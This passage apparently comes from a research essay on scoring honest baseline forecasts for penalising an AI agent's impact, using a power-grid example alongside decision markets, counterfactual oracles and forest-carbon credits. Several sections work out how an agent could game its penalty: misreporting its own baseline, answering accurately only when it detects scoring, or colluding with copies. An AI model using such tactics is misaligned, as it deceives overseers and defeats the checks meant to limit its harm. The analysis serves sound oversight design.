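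In July, METR (2026) still considered a comparison of researchers with and without AI ideal, but very difficult to carry out accurately. Its assessment of Anthropic, published in November, shows how uncertain estimates can be without one. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It had no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare with, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

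METR returned to randomization later that month in a pilot with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

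Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold tasks they disliked, and nobody had to work without AI. The reference policy was now to work with an older AI. A grid operator whose planners refused to take back any districts could likewise use last year's AI as the reference policy. Held-out weeks would then be cheap and easy to arrange. But if the operator did this every year, each new system could move a little further from what the planners used to do, and no penalty would reflect the total change.

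## Rewarding honest predictions about an action that is not taken

Held-out occasions can show that a forecast of the reference world is wrong, but without them the forecast goes unscored. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that forecasts for actions not chosen become counterfactuals, so nobody can evaluate them. A forecaster with no stake in the result might just be careless about these forecasts, but one who gains from an error has a reason to make it.

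An agent that supplies its own baseline, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, gains from misreporting it. If its penalty is KL(P‖Q̂), it can reduce the penalty to zero by reporting Q̂ = P, in effect claiming that whatever it plans to bring about would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, severe outages occur in 10% of weeks under the AI and 0.01% under the planners, so the penalty should be 0.596 nats. If the agent reports that the planners would also have had severe outages in 10% of weeks, the penalty is zero. The agent doesn't have to search for an error, as it would if it were exploiting a forecaster's honest mistakes.

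Scoring the agent's forecasts on held-out weeks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the agent expects its forecast to earn κ times a logarithmic score under the reference policy, and to affect a penalty with weight λ. For a given P, it will choose the Q̂ that maximizes

κ Σ Q(y) log Q̂(y) + λ Σ P(y) log Q̂(y)

The best report is a mixture of the truth and the agent's own plans:

Q̂ = (κQ + λP) / (κ + λ)

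(This derivation is original, as are the grid calculations below.) In the outage example, the results are:

| Weight of the score relative to the penalty, κ/λ | Outage probability the agent reports | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.0011 | 0.36 |
| 999 | 0.0002 | 0.53 |
| Honest report | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

Even when the score counts 99 times as much as the penalty, the agent avoids two-fifths of what it should pay.

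*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters with a personal interest in the decision they inform. In one example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest so that honesty gives the forecaster the highest total payoff. The rule works fully only if the mayor knows exactly how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor has only partial knowledge, Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster would misstate the forecast and how much worse the mayor's decision could be.

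The grid operator knows the agent's stake in Q̂ exactly, because the operator wrote the penalty. But a payment that cancelled this stake would also cancel the part of the penalty that compares P with Q̂, and the agent could then depart from the reference world without being penalized. It is simpler to get Q̂ from a separate forecaster whose pay does not depend on the penalty.

### Scoring rules and decisions

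A scoring rule gives a forecast p the score S(p, y) when the outcome is y, so a forecaster who believes q expects a score of Σ q(y) S(p, y). As before, the rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

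The quadratic score is strictly proper:

S(p, y) = 2p(y) − Σ p²

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p is Σ q² − Σ (p − q)². The second term is the cost of misreporting. Someone who believes the chance of an outage is 10% but says 20% gives up 0.02 on average.

The first term, Σ q², depends on how predictable the outcome is. It equals 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for a fair coin. A weather forecaster cannot change this term. But if the operator uses the forecast to choose an action, the forecaster can gain by steering the operator toward the action with the more predictable result.

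*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision maker always takes the action with the better forecast and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. An honest forecaster expects a score of ln(0.5), or −0.69. If the forecaster instead gives the first action a probability of 0.2 and forecasts the second honestly, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast for the first action is never scored because that action isn't taken.

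Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer does not have to specify which outcomes are better. A designer who is willing to specify this can instead let an expert recommend an action and pay the expert a share of the results. But a recommendation is not enough to compute an outcome penalty, which depends on the probability of every outcome under the reference policy.

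The same problem appears when several experts revise a shared forecast and each earns the improvement in its score. In an example from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes the figure for solar should be 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar figure, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average for the correction.

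Suppose the grid operator lets the planners run a district only when the outage rate forecast for them is lower than the AI's. If a forecaster overstates the planners' rate, the planners don't run the district and nobody can test the forecast. The AI's penalty is also calculated from the overstated rate, so it is too small.

### Dividing the score by the action's probability

Chen and colleagues show that strict honesty about every action requires the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker takes action j with probability φⱼ, the forecaster's score for that action is divided by φⱼ. With s̄ⱼ as the expected score for the forecast about action j, the forecaster's total expectation is

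Σ φⱼ · (s̄ⱼ / φⱼ) = Σ s̄ⱼ

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster cannot gain by influencing them. Each forecast has the same average payoff as if the operator were certain to take the action it concerns. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) add in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters who care only about their average payoff don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero.

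Held-out occasions give the reference policy a positive probability, but when that probability is small, payments become erratic. If the planners run 1% of district-weeks, the operator has to multiply each score for their forecast by 100. A forecaster who gave an outage a probability of 0.0001 would then score −921 if it occurred, instead of −9.2.

Suppose the current forecast for a district with old equipment is 1%, the true rate under the planners is 1.6%, and a forecaster corrects the forecast. The forecaster is paid by the improvement in the logarithmic score. If every forecast could be scored, the payment per district-week would average about 0.0015 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If 1% are held out and the payments are multiplied by 100, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.6. For the expected total to reach twice its standard deviation, the forecaster would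 need about 6,000 district-weeks in the first case and 600,000 in the second. On a grid with 100 districts, 600,000 district-weeks take more than a century.

A forecaster who dislikes risk, or might go bankrupt, could reasonably refuse such terms. Wang and Pfeiffer's 2021 paper proposes shifting the risk to the operator, who sells forecasters securities that pay 1/φ dollars, here $100, if the operator takes a given action and a given outcome follows. Forecasters can't lose more than the purchase price, but the operator can no longer limit its own losses in advance. Outside insurers could take on part of the risk.

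Hudson also objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that they may not know the exact probability they assign to each action. The first objection matters less for an outcome penalty, since designers should choose a reference policy they would be willing to run. The second is serious if managers can overrule the draw. If they cancel half of the planners' weeks, the true probability is 0.5% and the multiplier should be 200.

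Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid randomization by scoring forecasters on how well they predict a signal instead of the outcome. The decision maker keeps this signal private, and it correlates with how well an action would work. Because the signal exists whatever the decision, the decision maker can always take the best action. In simulations with two actions and signals that matched the true outcome two-thirds of the time, the market's decisions became about as good as those of an ideal reasoner with everyone's information.

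On the grid, the signal could be the result of an engineer's private inspection of a transformer. The forecaster would have a reason to predict that result honestly, but the operator would then have to convert it into an outage rate under the planners. The scores don't test this conversion, which is itself a claim about the reference world.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its ordinary score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others:

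Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters j

The scores always add up to zero. Steering the decision maker toward a predictable action raises everyone's ordinary score equally, so nobody gains from it.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose forecaster A gives the first action a 20% chance of success while forecaster B honestly gives it 50%. Under an optimistic decision rule that Hudson considers, the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. The decision maker therefore still takes the first action, and A expects to lose 0.22 to B. If A exaggerated the second action's chance of success, the decision maker would take that action and A would lose for the exaggeration. Hudson proves that with this rule, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone) and all the forecasts for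 that action are honest. He also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can do this.

However, the guarantee covers only the action taken, so it doesn't extend to a baseline, which concerns an action not taken. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the reference policy, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate. If one forecaster understates the value of an untaken action badly enough, another can outscore them by making it look attractive enough for the decision maker to take. This limits the size of errors but doesn't eliminate them.

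The decision maker still has to choose the reference policy sometimes to strictly reward honest predictions about it. Hudson improves on Chen and colleagues by allowing the randomization to leave out actions the decision maker would never want. A grid operator could choose at random between the AI's schedule and the planners', with zero probability of choosing no maintenance. If those two schedules are the only options, joint scoring requires the same held-out weeks as before.

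In theory, another of Hudson's rules makes the forecast for every action honest without randomization. The decision maker takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, and chooses the best action only if they agree about everything. On the grid, if the forecasters disagreed about the planners, the operator would run the planners to see who was right. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the threat of this test keeps them honest and the operator never has to carry it out. But real forecasts always differ slightly, and Hudson notes that with even a little noise, the choice of action no longer depends on what the decision maker wants.

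Most of Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true distribution. Two forecasters trained on the same maintenance records might instead share the same mistake, and then their agreement would not show that they were right. The theorems also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. If two of them want the AI's penalty to be low, they can both overstate the planners' outage rate by the same amount and score zero, as they would if honest. Either could score higher by breaking this arrangement, but two copies of one model might be able to rely on each other not to.

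Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network predicted the outcomes, and its training accounted for how its predictions changed a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, because the network learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. The user's results stopped improving at about the same point. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also stopped the steering in networks that had already learned it, and the version that compared two differing predictions did so faster than training in which predictions could not influence the user. The forecasters in this version had somewhat different information, which is mild evidence that the method can tolerate disagreement, though the simulation gave them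 no stake in the decision.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017 to deal with forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If planners read a forecast of many outages, they may send extra crews and prevent the outages. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore have a reason to look for self-fulfilling answers.

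The counterfactual oracle works in four steps:

1. The oracle writes its answer where nobody can see it.
2. A random event, with a probability of perhaps 1%, erases the answer before anyone reads it.
3. If the answer was erased, people wait for the outcome and an automatic system scores the stored answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If the answer was not erased, people read it and the oracle receives a fixed reward that does not depend on what it wrote.

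The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it, so its best strategy is to describe what happens in that case. Such a forecast could serve as a baseline. If the random event also deletes the AI's schedule and the planners write their own, the oracle's best answer is the distribution of outcomes under the planners' schedule. The weeks when the AI's schedule is deleted are then held-out occasions, which give the oracle a reason to be honest and let the operator check its forecast.

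The researcher Wei Dai argued in 2019 that in machine learning, a counterfactual oracle amounts to supervised learning with randomly chosen training episodes. The occasions when the oracle's answer is erased supply training examples with known answers, and on the other occasions people use its answers as usual. Because the training episodes are chosen at random, their questions come from the same range as the questions whose answers people rely on, and they keep up with changes in the world.

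The scheme rewards or corrects the oracle only when its answer is erased, so its honesty when people read the answer depends on how its training generalizes. A system that could detect whether its answer would be erased could be accurate in those cases and write anything in the rest. Erased answers also have to stay unread. If an oracle might be predicting a national blackout, officials will want to recover the erased answer, and a system that expects them to do so no longer has a reason to predict what would happen if no one read it.

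Another difficulty arises when several oracles erase their answers independently. Suppose two companies each run an oracle for the same grid, and each erases 1% of its answers. When the first company erases an answer, the public still reads the second oracle's answer 99% of the time. Suppose also that a published blackout warning leads so many people to charge batteries at once that a blackout follows 90% of the time, compared with 1% without a warning. If both oracles predict blackouts, a blackout occurs in about 89% of the weeks when the first oracle's answer is erased, because the public usually still sees the second oracle's warning. The same is true with the oracles reversed, so both predictions score well. If neither oracle predicts a blackout, those forecasts are accurate too.

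The companies would have to coordinate to use a single draw that erased both answers, but this would prevent the false alarms from supporting each other, since nobody would see a warning in the weeks that count. The same problem arises with one oracle if a question takes a year to settle and people read its later answers in the meantime.

### Markets that cancel their bets

Prediction markets pay traders for accuracy without a central forecaster. A contract might pay $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless some condition holds, such as the planners running a district. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that in 1999 he proposed using such markets to guide decisions. He later gave the name futarchy to a system of government that does so.

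The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that conditional prices reflect correlation instead of the effects of a decision. In Dynomight's main example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market. When the markets close, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 if it lands heads, and cancels the other market.

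Coin A is the better choice before traders learn anything more. But suppose they learn before the close whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, its market is cancelled and buyers get their money back. If it always lands heads, buyers win. Someone who pays 90 cents for coin B beforehand gets either a refund or a 10-cent profit. No payment rule can remove this bias while cancelled bets always get refunds, because nobody's payoff in those cases depends on how coin B would have landed.

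Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned the example into a real market in which the nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, the price of coin B quickly rose to about 90%, far above both 59% and the price of coin A. Another user created markets on the two coins' prices to try to correct the gap, but it remained.

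Hanson accepted that the prices were badly biased but disputed how much this matters. He attributed the bias to a particular order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then decides. In Bailey's market, the price was no longer misleading at the close, when everyone knew what coin B was. Dynomight answered with a version where the bias lasts to the end. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organizer settles the markets immediately. If it is 2, the organizer reveals coin B, and on any other number the organizer waits. If coin B is trading higher, its market is as likely to settle before the reveal as after it. Its fair price is then 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, until the decision.

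Hanson agreed about this case too. As a remedy, he proposes opening a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options, so that no information can arrive between the price and the choice. He also recommends letting people with inside information trade. The newsletter article calls the coin market artificial because traders knew the exact odds, the secret about one option was revealed before the market closed, and the prices alone determined the result. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which endangers elections but is not a reason to give them up.

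The experiment does settle the narrower question. A conditional price can be far from the effect of the action even when every trader understands the situation. How often this happens depends on whether decision makers know or learn things that traders do not, and on a power grid they usually do. Managers would hear about a failing transformer before deciding who runs the district. (Manifold users also ran a market that chose moves in rock-paper-scissors and won four games to three. The bets on unchosen moves were cancelled, so the win does not show whether those prices were right.)

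Both sides accept that random decisions remove the bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise adopt, which he thinks does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random. This would provide the estimates of what happens without a change that are needed for a baseline. A reader replied that the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and an example shows why. Suppose a random draw puts the planners in charge of a district in 5% of weeks, and their outage rate in those weeks is 1.6%. Managers also put them in charge in 10% of the remaining weeks, always quiet ones with an outage rate of 0.2%. A market conditional on "the planners run the district" should settle near 0.7%, while one conditional on "the draw chose the planners" should settle near 1.6%.

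Rare conditions also weaken the incentive to trade. According to the newsletter article, nobody will correct a price if a savings account pays more than the trade would. A trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and believes it is worth 80 cents expects a 60% gain if the condition is certain to hold, but only 0.6% if it holds 1% of the time. Larger payouts would restore the incentive, but with the same large swings as before.

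### Forest-carbon baselines

Carbon markets have paid people according to predicted baselines for years. A project that protects a forest can sell credits for the deforestation it prevents, under a scheme known as REDD+. In simplified form,

credits = (predicted forest loss without the project − observed loss) × carbon per hectare

Satellites can measure the observed loss. The first term is a forecast of the loss without the project, which developers traditionally prepared themselves, using methods that a certification body approved and auditors checked. A higher forecast gives the developer more credits to sell, so the developer, like an agent that reports its own Q̂, has an incentive to exaggerate how bad things would have been otherwise.

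Subtracting the observed loss from the predicted baseline magnifies the baseline's relative error. Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be lost without the project, the true figure is 400, and satellites show a loss of 300. The baseline is too high by a factor of 2.5, but the project receives credit for saving 700 hectares when it saved 100, which is too high by a factor of seven.

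West and colleagues compared the developers' baselines with synthetic controls, which are weighted combinations of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation resembled that of each project. In 2020, they reported that developers of projects in the Brazilian Amazon had consistently assumed more deforestation than occurred in the control areas. In 2023, they reported in Science that most of the 26 projects they studied in six countries had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than their developers claimed. For the 18 projects with enough information, developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

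These gaps do not prove that developers lied. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell in the early years of the projects studied in 2020, partly because of national policy, and West and colleagues attribute part of the gap there to this fall. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in good faith would have been wrong in the same direction, and the payment scheme offered no reward for noticing the change.

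Mitchard and colleagues replied that the 2023 study used unsuitable forest data, matched projects with poor controls and made calculation errors, all of which made successful projects harder to detect. The dispute is hard to settle because the control areas are themselves a prediction of the reference world. Areas with similar past deforestation would understate what the projects prevented if developers chose forests that faced unusual threats, and overstate it if they chose forests that nobody was likely to clear.

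Other comparisons have found more benefit. In 2022, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues matched small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots elsewhere and estimated that deforestation was 47% lower in the projects' first five years. Those projects could still have been heavily over-credited, since a project can halve deforestation and claim to have prevented several times as much as it did. Probst and colleagues combined earlier evaluations in a 2024 study and estimated that about a quarter of credits from avoided deforestation represented real reductions. In 2025, Tang and colleagues also found partial gains and continued over-crediting. Studies with different controls agree that projects have been over-credited, but the amount is still uncertain.

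Verra, the largest certification body for these credits, introduced a new method in 2023 that takes much of the forecast away from developers. It starts from deforestation data for a whole region and divides the expected loss among projects using risk maps. This removes the most direct way to inflate a baseline, although developers can still choose to start projects where the map overstates the danger. To test the new baselines directly, a certifier could accept more forests than it has money for and draw lots to decide which ones get a project. The forests not chosen would show how much clearing happens without a project, provided the projects did not push loggers into them.

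## Using experiments from other times, places and simulators

An operator who cannot run the reference policy on a particular grid may be able to test the forecaster in a setting where that policy did run. This tests the forecasting method, and the result applies to Q̂ only if the two settings are alike in the relevant ways.

| Evidence | What goes in | What the operator tests | What must stay the same |
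|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the AI arrived | Records up to a past date | A forecast of what happened next under the planners | The planners' methods and how the grid responds to them |
| Trial at another site | Results there, plus data on how the sites differ | The outage rate under the planners in each kind of week | The rate within each kind of week |
| Simulator or learned model | Starting conditions and a schedule | Simulated results against real ones | The way the real system works, and the kinds of situation the model has to handle |
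| Short trial | Early measurements, plus older records of what followed similar ones | A prediction of the long-run outcome | The link between early measurements and later outcomes |

### Forecasting from a past date

In a backtest, the forecaster gets only the records that existed on some past date and predicts what came next. The grid operator could pick a date nine years ago, ask for each district's outage rate over the following weeks, and score the predictions against the rates recorded for those weeks. It could then move the date forward and repeat the test.

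Backtests can check the long forecasts needed for a baseline in which the AI was never deployed. Held-out weeks cannot do this once the AI has altered the grid. If all 60 weeks of a forecast fall before the AI arrived, the planners ran the grid throughout and the records show the result. But ten years of records allow only eight separate tests, because they contain only eight 60-week periods that do not overlap. Together these give 800 district-weeks of evidence about the sixtieth week. If the outage rate is 1%, that includes about eight outages, and one storm could cause most of them.

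Hindsight can make a backtest too easy. Suppose an engineer added ice thickness to the model after an ice storm in year seven. In a backtest from year six, the model would appear to anticipate a risk that nobody was tracking at the time. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), itself a retrospective test, describes a stronger design in which researchers timestamp the model, its prompts, its inputs and its forecasts before the outcomes exist.

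The grid operator could do this by freezing the forecaster a year before the AI starts. The planners would run the grid for 5,200 district-weeks that year and have about 52 outages if the true rate is 1%. A forecast of 0.7% implies about 36 outages. If outages are independent, the operator would have roughly a two-in-three chance of rejecting that forecast.

A never-deployed baseline leaves out the AI's work, so a forecaster that passed the backtest should keep working unless something else changes, such as the climate, the demand for power or the planners' own methods. A stepwise baseline includes the AI's work, which no earlier record covers. For example, if the AI has run transformers hotter than the planners ever allowed, even a forecaster with a perfect ten-year record has no data on planners taking over such transformers. The operator can roughly gauge this risk by backtesting across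 an earlier large change, such as the year the grid added a lot of solar power, and measuring how much accuracy fell.

### Trials at other sites

Planners may still run other grids, or another operator may have run a randomized trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when results from one population apply to another, which they call transportability. In their main example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles estimates the effect of a treatment in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can keep the age-specific results and weight them by New York's ages:

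P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here z is the age group, do(x) means that someone imposed treatment x, and the asterisk marks New York.

For the grid, x is the planners' schedule and z is the weather. Suppose districts under the planners have outages in 2% of weeks with severe weather and 0.1% of other weeks. At a trial site where 10% of weeks are severe, the outage rate is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029

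At a deployment site where 30% of weeks are severe, the operator should expect

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0067

An operator who copied the figure of 0.0029 would set the baseline at less than half its correct value, and would penalize the AI for effects of the local weather.

Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty about conditions rare in the trial. A trial of 1,000 district-weeks would include about 100 in severe weather, about two of them with outages. The 95% interval for the outage rate in severe weather would run from about 0.2% to 7%. From this uncertainty alone, the rate at the deployment site could be anywhere from about 0.14% to 2.2%.

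### When an unrecorded factor also differs

Suppose that in severe weather, districts with old power lines have outages in 6% of weeks and districts with new lines in 1%, but nobody recorded the age of the lines. If 20% of districts at the trial site have old lines, the severe-weather rate there is 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.02, as before. If 60% of districts at the deployment site have old lines, the severe-weather rate there is 0.04 and the overall rate is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.0127. The formula still predicts 0.0067, and a larger trial at the trial site would only make the operator more confident in that wrong answer.

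Adjusting can also create an error. Pearl and Bareinboim consider researchers who have no data on age and record language proficiency as a proxy. If proficiency differs between the cities, New Yorkers may be older, or they may learn languages at a different age. In the second case the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

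Similarly, the grid's records might contain official storm warnings instead of the weather. Suppose the weather is the same at both sites, but the deployment site has warnings in 30% of weeks because its weather service is more cautious than the trial site's. The right baseline is then 0.0029, but reweighting would raise it to 0.0067.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the policy itself affects z, the right weights are the shares of each z that the policy would produce at the new site. Suppose that under the planners, districts where trees have overgrown the lines have outages in 1% of weeks, and other districts in 0.1%. Under the planners, 10% of districts would be overgrown, but the AI has let this rise to 50%. The never-deployed baseline is then 0.19%. Using the current share of overgrown districts would give 0.55%, which is correct only for a stepwise baseline that looks one week ahead.

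Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such differences with a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and marks each mechanism that may differ between the two places. They describe a procedure for working out from the diagram whether the available data are enough and, if so, which formula to use. The diagram has to come from knowledge of the two places, because leaving off a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both, and if every mechanism is marked, the trial contributes nothing.

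An operator with records from several human-planned grids can test some of these assumptions by predicting each grid's outage rate from the others. The most relevant comparison is with the deployment site's records from before the AI was introduced.

### Learned world models

Robotics offers some of the most direct tests of learned simulators, because researchers can run the same policy on a real robot and in the simulator. One kind of simulator, a video world model, generates what the robot's camera would show after each action. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers measure each policy's success rate in both settings and calculate the correlation between the two rates across policies.

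Recent papers report high correlations between predicted and real success rates. The correlation was 0.95 in *ProWorld* (2026), over three policies and four tasks, and 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), with 20 real and 50 simulated runs for each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 judging from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

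The test with the highest correlation was easier in one respect, because the world model received the actions that each policy had taken in the real session. Those actions can reveal what happened. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup twice has probably missed it once. In *ProWorld*, the policies chose their actions based on the images the model had generated so far. This is closer to predicting a reference world, where both the outages and the planners' decisions are hypothetical.

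High correlations can also hide errors in the predicted success rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real rates do not always match, and considers the tests useful mainly for ranking policies. The errors often make policies look better than they are. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models generated successful grasps where the robot had failed, and a line fitted to their predictions put a policy with a 10% success rate at about 18%. *DreamTrue*'s own method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the true results came from a physics simulator instead of real robots. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real runs per policy and task.

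An average error of seven points may be acceptable for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it is too large to be useful for an outage that happens in 1% of weeks. An agent that used such an optimistic model to preview its own schedules would also miss some of the harm they cause.

*PlayWorld* also compared the predicted and real frequencies of each type of failure, which are closer to what a KL penalty requires than a single success rate is. The two distributions broadly matched for several representative policies.

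A successful test of a simulator applies only to the version and settings that the researchers used. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. With only two sampling steps, the models that had learned their internal representations purely by reconstructing images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The models with temporal training kept the right order.

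A grid operator who wanted to speed up a simulator would therefore have to test it again and check whether the AI's schedules lead to conditions missing from the test data. Even if the data include those conditions, agreement with ordinary logs cannot prove that a simulator is accurate.

### Language models that predict experiments

Some reference worlds depend on how people react, and researchers have begun to predict those reactions with language models. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments in the United States with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 the material the participants saw and asked it to simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans. They then calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers between experimental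 conditions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, as good as human forecasters or better. For unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

A result can become public before its paper does, so a publication date after a model's training cut-off does not rule out memory. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used 39 papers released after the models' cut-offs. Its screening included searching for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asking the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported none for the 39 papers, but they did recall results from papers that the screening had excluded.

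The economist Steve Bickley, discussing the version of the GPT-4 study published in Nature, reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. An error like that can ruin a baseline even when the correlation is high. Suppose the AI's measured outage rate is 2% and the planners' true rate is 1%. A forecaster who doubled the difference would put the planners' rate at zero, which would make the KL penalty infinite. Bickley also reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

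Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared errors in predicted answers with errors in predicted effects. They used an experiment that tested 11 climate-related interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and three small language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They compared the models with two kinds of regression fitted to human data:

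| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer, in points out of 100 | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error in the effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Both kinds of error were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. One reason may be that the models linked beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

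Li and Ji also chose prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of the control group, which is the best a researcher could do without experimental results. The prompt that matched best included examples from similar respondents, but it made predictions of effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about actions, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

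How much this matters for a penalty depends on where P comes from. If the operator measures P and predicts only Q̂, the forecast needs to match the distribution of outcomes under the reference policy, so a control group is the right comparison. But an agent choosing between schedules has to predict both P and Q̂. Li and Ji's results suggest that a good match with the planners' records would then be weak evidence that the predicted difference is right.

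Predictions of overall response rates can also be wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 10% of people hold a minority view and the model predicts 0.1%. An AI that changed nobody's mind would receive a KL penalty of about 0.37 nats, when it should receive none.

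Clinical trials are a harder test. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used 7,207 registered trials and measured skill against a reference prediction that ignores the treatment. Simulators trained on the trial registry did not beat this reference, and language models had a modest skill of 0.20. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the results contained only 58% to 70%. The paper concludes that good accuracy on held-out trials does not justify shrinking or replacing a control group.

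Companies also sell language models that predict which of two web page designs will win a randomized test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the new design wins most of the tests in published collections, so a model that always picks the new design is right about 75% to 85% of the time but doesn't help anyone choose between designs. The paper's held-out test was inconclusive. A grid operator can avoid being misled in the same way by requiring a forecaster to beat a simple rule, such as predicting last year's outage rate for each district.

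### What an agent's competence implies

An agent that performs well in many different conditions presumably knows a lot about how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The agent sees some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. Richens and Everitt then shift the environment by changing a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it at one value. They also allow random mixtures of such shifts and tell the agent which mixture applies.

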